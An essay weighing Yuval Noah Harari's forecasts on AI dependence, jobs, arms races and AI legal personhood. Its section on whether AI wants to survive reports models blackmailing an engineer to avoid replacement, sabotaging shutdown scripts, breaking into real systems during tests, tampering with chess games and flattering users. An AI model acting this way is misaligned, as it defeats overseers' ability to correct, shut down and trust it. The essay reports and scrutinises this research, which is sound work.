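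Even the United States, the leader in AI, depends on others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres there, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A country can also host part of the industry without controlling it. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements. Vietnam hosts four of them, including the assembly and testing of chips, but Vietnamese firms are linked to only one.

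*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) modelled trade in computing power for 85 countries and found that selling it would rarely help poorer countries with cheap electricity catch up. Most of the cost is hardware, which has a world price, so production costs differ between countries by only 12–20%. Modest problems with regulation, finance or trust can cancel the advantage of cheap power.

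Free models offer a better way out. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run it and no foreign company can switch it off. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models trail closed ones by looking up when a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The calculation leaves out models that companies keep to themselves. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* put it at roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for as easily.

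A delay of a few months hardly makes a country a colony, but running the models still takes computers. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers (Krywko, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, 2026). Users also cannot fully check or rebuild the models they download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

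The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that developing countries can benefit from AI without building giant models if they adapt it to local needs and avoid relying on one supplier. This seems a sensible answer to economic dependence, but it would do nothing to stop foreigners from collecting files on a country's politicians. That requires data protection and good counter-intelligence.

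### The useless class

Harari accepted in 2020 that automation would create jobs as well as destroy them, but he doubted that people could learn the new skills fast enough. He gave the example of a truck driver who, even if he managed to become a software engineer, would soon have to retrain again, because Harari expected "a cascade of ever bigger disruptions" and no new equilibrium. Those who could not keep up would form the useless class. Harari thought being useless was much worse than being exploited, presumably because employers still need the workers they exploit, and those workers can go on strike.

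The early evidence is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by a relative 13% since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Software development was among the affected occupations, so the career Harari imagined for his truck driver had become harder to enter. This supports his point about repeated disruption, although he had expected older workers to suffer most.

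Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Neither study covers the far more capable models of 2026, so they cannot settle whether Harari's forecast will come true, but they show that a useless class had not appeared by the time their data ended.

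Harari also assumes that people who lose their economic value lose their political importance. Pensioners are a counterexample, since most do no paid work but politicians court them because they vote. Oil states give him some support. Their governments can live on oil revenue without taxing their citizens much, and the political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. The political importance of the unemployed in the future may depend on whether they get the vote before the economy stops needing them, and whether they keep it.

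### Football rules for an arms race

Harari proposed a set of global rules. He said that every country claims not to want killer robots or genetically engineered babies, but feels it must create them first because it cannot trust its rivals. If this race continues, he said, it does not matter who wins, because "the loser will be humanity". He offered the football World Cup as a model. France and Croatia compete fiercely, but they can play only because they have agreed on the same rules. Countries could likewise stay loyal to their own people while agreeing on how to regulate dangerous technologies and share the benefits of AI.

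Countries can agree on the rules of football more easily than on limits to weapons. A team that insists on its own rules gets no match, so every team gains by agreeing, whereas a country in an arms race may gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose each of two countries would most like to develop a weapon alone, would next prefer that neither did, and would least like to be the only one without it. Each then does better by building the weapon, whatever the other does, so both build it, even though both would prefer that neither had. Violations are also harder to detect in an arms race, because a laboratory can work in secret, while a football match has a referee and thousands of witnesses.

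In the debate with Ren, Harari said that nobody can win an all-out nuclear war, which helped the Cold War powers agree on limits, but that many people believe "with some good reason" that they can win an AI arms race. This is hard to reconcile with his statement two days later that the winner does not matter. He may have meant that one country could beat its rivals and still leave everyone worse off, but a government that expects to win would still be harder to persuade to accept limits than one facing nuclear war.

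Couldry and Mejias put less faith in agreements between the leading powers. They helped found the Non-Aligned Technologies Movement, named after the countries that refused to join either side in the Cold War. It calls for boycotts of exploitative technology and taxes on the largest companies. They also warn that "technological sovereignty" can become as much of a threat as data colonialism when nationalist governments practise it, citing Russia and Iran.

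The concentration of hardware might make Harari's rules easier to enforce. One company makes nearly all advanced chips and a few others own most of the supply, so inspectors could count them, though they would miss some. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power.

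## AI as an agent, a master of language and a legal person

In 2020 Harari said that people in San Francisco or Beijing could use AI to dominate other countries. He said he was not describing "a science fiction scenario of robots rebelling against humans" but, in the text published by the World Economic Forum, "far more primitive AI". In 2026 he also feared AI itself, and compared it to hired soldiers who overthrow the king who hired them.

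Harari had already predicted some of this in 2020. He expected algorithms to decide who gets a job or a loan, and predicted that in a couple of decades no human would understand the financial system. In 2026 he thought this might happen within ten years, only slightly earlier than his first estimate, but he now expected AI to invent the system that people could not understand. This change also makes his earlier remedy of global rules less certain, because governments that agree on rules must still be able to make AI follow them.

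### From a knife to an immigrant

The Digital Watch transcript shows that Harari built the 2026 speech up to a single question for leaders. He began by comparing AI to a knife. A person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to murder someone, but AI, he said, is "a knife that can decide by itself". He added that AI can invent new kinds of knives, music, medicine and money, and that it can lie. In a later interview with Jiménez Barca, *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), he gave Google's AlphaGo program as a real example of this creativity, because it beat a champion of the board game Go in 2016 by inventing a new way to play.

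Harari then asked whether AI can think. He invited the audience to observe their own minds, where many people notice words appearing and forming sentences without knowing why those words came. If thinking means putting words in order, he said, AI already does it better than many people. AI can even come up with the sentence "AI thinks, therefore AI am." He doubted that human minds are so different from AI, which critics call "glorified autocomplete" because it predicts the next word.

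He concluded that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", including law, books and religion. He thought Judaism was especially vulnerable, because it gives people authority for learning the words in its books, and no human can remember all of them. People would still have wisdom that words cannot express, and feelings such as pain and love, which nobody has shown that AI has. He said that some believers have always put the letter of scripture above the spirit of love, and that their conflict with other people will now become one between humans and AIs.

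Finally, he compared AI systems to immigrants who travel at the speed of light and need no visas. He said they would bring benefits as doctors, teachers and even border guards, but would also take jobs, transform art, religion and romance, and probably be loyal to a company or government in the United States or China. He asked the leaders whether they would recognise AI systems as legal persons and, if not, how they would stop it.

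Harari's weakest premise is that thinking consists of putting words in order. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and two colleagues pointed to people who have lost nearly all language through brain damage but can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems. Human thought must therefore involve more than words. This matters for Harari's claim that human identity will collapse, but much less for his practical warning, because a program that gives better legal advice will attract clients whether or not anyone calls that thinking.

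Harari also gave no reason to expect AI to favor the letter over the spirit. A model trained on both statutes and love poems can produce arguments for mercy as fluently as arguments for a strict reading.

The immigrant comparison combines the fear that an AI will stay loyal to a foreign company with the fear that it will rebel and obey nobody, and the two do not fit together well. The first is still the danger Harari described in 2020, because a loyal AI is the company's instrument. A government could escape a disloyal supplier by running a downloadable model on its own computers, but this would not protect it from a model that disobeys everyone.

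### Who decides what the words mean

AI may soon write most legal documents and draw on more case law than any judge, but this does not mean it will decide what the law is. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a legal system depends on officials accepting certain tests for what counts as law, such as whether parliament passed a rule. On this view, even a perfectly drafted bill has no legal force until parliament passes it.

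The Talmud has a famous story about this problem. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with the other rabbis about whether an oven can become ritually impure. Miracles support him, and then a voice from heaven declares that he is right. Rabbi Joshua replies that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands. If rabbis could overrule God on a question of Jewish law, they would be unlikely to defer to a program because it has a better memory.

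Christian churches also grant authority for reasons other than knowledge of the Bible. A scholar who knows it much better than a Catholic priest cannot replace him at Mass without being ordained. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV wrote in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* that AI systems do not "bear responsibility for consequences" and that those who design and deploy them must remain accountable.

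Authority could still pass to AI informally. An overworked judge might sign whatever ruling an AI program drafts, and a believer might take a religious question to a chatbot instead of a rabbi. The court and the synagogue would keep their formal powers but use them less. This is the most plausible version of Harari's warning, and it depends more on people's habits than on how well AI writes.

Harari made a more careful claim in an October 2026 conversation, published as The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He said AI can take over a religion if its followers believe that ultimately "the text controls everything". This claim is easier to defend, but the story of the oven suggests that even the "religion of the book" does not fully meet the condition.

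### Tracey's objections

Irene Tracey, the host, pointed out that people are used to machines beating them. Cars are faster than runners, but a robot that outran Usain Bolt would impress people less than Bolt does, because they value his effort and struggle. She thought readers might likewise prefer Harari's books to an AI's. Harari replied that people never defined themselves by running. He asked whether a client would follow a financial adviser with a life story she could empathise with, or an AI that had no emotions but gave better advice.

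Both were right, but about different things. Spectators pay to watch a person run, and chess fans still follow human champions decades after computers overtook them. But an investor mostly wants the money. Tracey's point gives novelists and athletes some hope of keeping their audience, but it does not suggest that people will stay in charge of pension funds.

Harari then told a story he called "part myth, part history". Vortigern, king of the Britons, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. They won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and divided, and took it over. Harari said leaders understand that human mercenaries may rebel, but expect AI to fight their wars without taking power from them. The story is a good warning against relying on a force one cannot dismiss, but the Anglo-Saxons had ambitions of their own, and Harari would still have to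 show that AI has any.

Tracey also asked how universities could keep humans thinking when students overuse ChatGPT. Harari answered that "at the present moment, we still think better", and that people cannot get critical thinking or moral evaluations from AI. His answer is hard to reconcile with his claim in the speech that AI already thinks better than many people, unless he meant that the best human thinkers still think better than AI.

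He expected the advantage to disappear. A horse can see one person hand another gold coins for it, but it cannot understand money. Humans might soon understand as little about a financial system designed by AI. Unlike horses, people make the rules of finance. A regulator could refuse to license any product that its staff cannot understand, although Harari had warned in the speech that this might cut the country off from American markets.

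Harari ended by discussing children who might interact mostly with AI from birth, which he called "the biggest and scariest psychological experiment in history". Tracey had just said that the human brain develops until about the age of 20 and that life experience shapes it, which is a reason to take his concern seriously. Neither cited evidence about how such a childhood would affect people.

### Does AI want to survive?

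Harari told the audience that events of the past four years had proved that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive". This claim has real experiments behind it, one of which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio described in Davos, in a conversation published as Center for Humane Technology's *The Race to Build God* (2026). The AI company Anthropic gave a model access to a company's emails, including two planted by the experimenters. One said that an engineer was about to replace the model, and the other revealed that the engineer was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair. Tristan Harris, speaking alongside Bengio, said that leading companies' models resorted to blackmail 79–96% of the time.

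Researchers disagree about why models do this. Bengio attributes it to developers training AI to imitate people, who do not want to die. Alternatively, a program trained to finish tasks may treat shutdown as just another obstacle, like a missing file.

Unclear instructions can also contribute to models' resistance to shutdown. In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated a test in which models had disabled a shutdown script to keep solving maths problems. When the researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. Palisade Research, which had designed the test, later reported that some models resisted despite explicit instructions, so confusion does not explain every case.

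*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when scientists relied on anecdotes and too readily saw human traits in the animals. It criticises studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, for lacking a strong theoretical framework. The warning applies to the blackmail experiment because a model trained on human writing might simply continue a plot common in fiction, in which an employee who faces replacement discovers a rival's secret.

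Accidents may be more informative than staged scenarios. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

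These incidents support Harari's claim that AI is an agent, but they do not show a will to survive. His warning does not depend on one, because a system that recklessly pursues an assigned goal can do great harm even if it has no drive to survive. For the same reason, he does not need his evolutionary argument that anything that wants to survive learns to lie. Bengio noted that chatbots flatter users to please them, which is a form of lying with no obvious connection to survival.

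In his conversation for The Nerve, Harari also argued that nobody knows of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. Chickens, for example, do not control humans. But managers often control cleverer engineers through contracts, budgets and the power to dismiss them, though such arrangements might fail if the gap in intelligence were as wide as the one between chickens and people. Harari proposed using existing AI systems in medicine and transport while giving up the race to build something more intelligent than humans.

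### "The watchers"

In the speech, Harari also said he had heard that day about a word AIs had coined for humans, "the watchers". He gave no source. The word may come from the odd vocabulary in the reasoning that some models write before answering. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, lists "watchers" with "craft", "gloom" and "marinade" among terms that become more frequent during training. Their meanings shift with context. If Harari had heard about this, the models had reused an ordinary English word without agreeing on it as a name for humanity.

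### Do agents excuse their makers?

Some critics think that calling AI an agent lets companies escape blame. *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, from the newsletter of the software company Electe, argues that it "quietly absolves the agents who actually decide". On this view, social media spreads outrage because executives chose to earn money that way, and describing the system as an alien intelligence turns their decisions into "a ghost story". The remedy would be to change the companies' incentives, which people know how to do, rather than contain an alien mind.

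This is a fair criticism of how Harari speaks, since his knife comparison doesn't mention a manufacturer. But an agent can make decisions while someone else remains responsible for them. For example, a dog decides whether to bite, but its owner still pays for the injury. Harari's opposition to legal personhood for AI is consistent with this, because he objects to companies in which no human is accountable.

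### What a legal person is

Harari said that AIs are "obviously not persons", since they have no body or mind. But a legal person is any entity, human or not, to which the law gives rights and duties, including the right to hold property or file a lawsuit. The company Alphabet can open a bank account, sue people and donate to a presidential campaign. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and two guardians speak for it. Hindu deities can own property in India, and in 2019 the Supreme Court awarded a disputed site in Ayodhya to the god Ram, whose human representatives had sued on his behalf.

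Harari called these arrangements legal fictions, because executives, guardians or trustees make the decisions. An AI could soon manage the account or file the lawsuit by itself. If the United States allowed this, he asked, would other countries block millions of American companies run by AI? Would they extend freedom of religion to a sect that an AI had founded?

Harari did not give his own answer in the speech, even when Tracey asked for it. In another conversation in Davos, with the physicist Max Tegmark, he called for a global ban on legal personhood for AI. Because he had not answered in the speech, Prophecy Update's *Yuval Harari’s Fantasy WEF AI Presentation* (2026), a post on a Christian blog, wrongly described him as making "a case for eventually granting personhood to AI".

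Future of Citizenship's *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*, written by a specialist in legal identity, agrees that AI is a poor fit for legal personality because that status exists to spread risk across a group of humans. For example, the president of a condominium board can have a staircase installed without risking personal ruin if someone falls. But the article also describes AI as "an intelligent, autonomous bale of hay", for which the law has no ready category, and criticizes Harari for proposing a ban without an alternative. One possible alternative is to hold an AI's owner liable, as a dog's owner is, though this works only while an owner exists and can pay.

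### Argentina's companies without people

In June 2026, within five months of Harari raising the question, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" that AI agents could run. Harari replied in the Financial Times. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, he warned that legal status for AI would be an all-purpose key to financial, economic and political systems.

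Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, a translation of Harari's article, gives his reasons. Harari cited an experiment in which AI models that were losing at chess tampered with the game to win, and he expected AI companies to exploit legal loopholes similarly. Unlike a human chief executive, an AI does not fear prison. An AI company might also do anything to avoid bankruptcy, since bankruptcy would make its existence meaningless. Milei had praised the Dutch East India Company as a model of innovation, and Harari answered that it had burned Jayakarta, today's Jakarta, and ruled an empire for its shareholders' profit.

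In Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), Milei responded that if AI companies are riskier, victims have even more need of a legal person with assets they can claim. He also argued that Harari's view of punishment is contradictory, because an AI that dreads bankruptcy as death has more to lose than an executive who fears prison, and so should be more careful. He pointed out that the Dutch state had authorized the East India Company to govern territory, wage war and sign treaties, powers no Argentine company would have.

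Milei was right about the history, but his argument about assets works only if the company has enough of them to cover the damage it causes. If a firm sets up an AI company with $10,000 and lets it take risks that cause $1 million of damage, the victims can recover at most 1% of their loss from it. Brakel, who opposes AI personhood on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark chairs, calls this a liability shield. Ordinary limited companies can be used the same way, but courts can also punish the people who run them if they commit fraud. Compulsory insurance would help victims more than personhood alone.

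Neither man's argument about bankruptcy is convincing. Brakel notes that operators can copy an AI system thousands of times overnight. If the same model runs a thousand companies, closing one of them does not shut down the model. Nobody knows whether the model would regard the closure as a punishment.

The Argentine plan was less radical than the slogan. The Next Web (2026) reports that legal commentators found a "human floor" in the draft, because any director who sets up or oversees an AI would still be liable for its actions. The plan was still a bill in late September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it an unprecedented leap into the void.

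### The law elsewhere

Several American states have moved the other way. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person, and an Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would do the same and also bar people from marrying an AI. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered American voters said AI should always remain a tool under human control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

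Some supporters of AI personhood argue for it on moral grounds. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, discusses the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who felt that refusing rights to AI resembled the reasoning of slave owners but finally rejected the comparison. The comparison would be much stronger if AI could suffer, but Harari said there was "zero evidence" that AIs feel anything.

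Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, opposes personhood for AI because he thinks people will be deceived by appearances. In an August 2025 essay, he argued that companies should not build AI that seems conscious, since users would start campaigning for its rights. He and Harari discussed the future of intelligence in *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), published in Microsoft's The Humanist Review. Harari gave a related warning that AI systems could use what they know about people to sway the debate about AI rights, according to the OECD's *Yuval Noah Harari Warns of AI Manipulation in Rights and Policy Debates* (2026). The persuasion experiments make this plausible even if the systems have little personal data.

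Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a middle position in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. A country could, for example, require an AI to hold money for paying damages but forbid it to donate to politicians. This would answer Harari's objection that personhood brings every legal power with it. But the limits might be hard to maintain in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that corporations' independent political spending is protected speech.

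A ban on legal personhood would also achieve less than Harari implied. He said that social media bots have been "functional persons" for at least a decade, but they needed only accounts to do this and had no legal status. An AI could trade through a bank account in the name of a human who approves whatever it suggests. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American rules for limited liability companies may already let software control one. A country that wants to keep humans in charge would therefore have to regulate who may operate accounts and companies, as well as who counts as a person.
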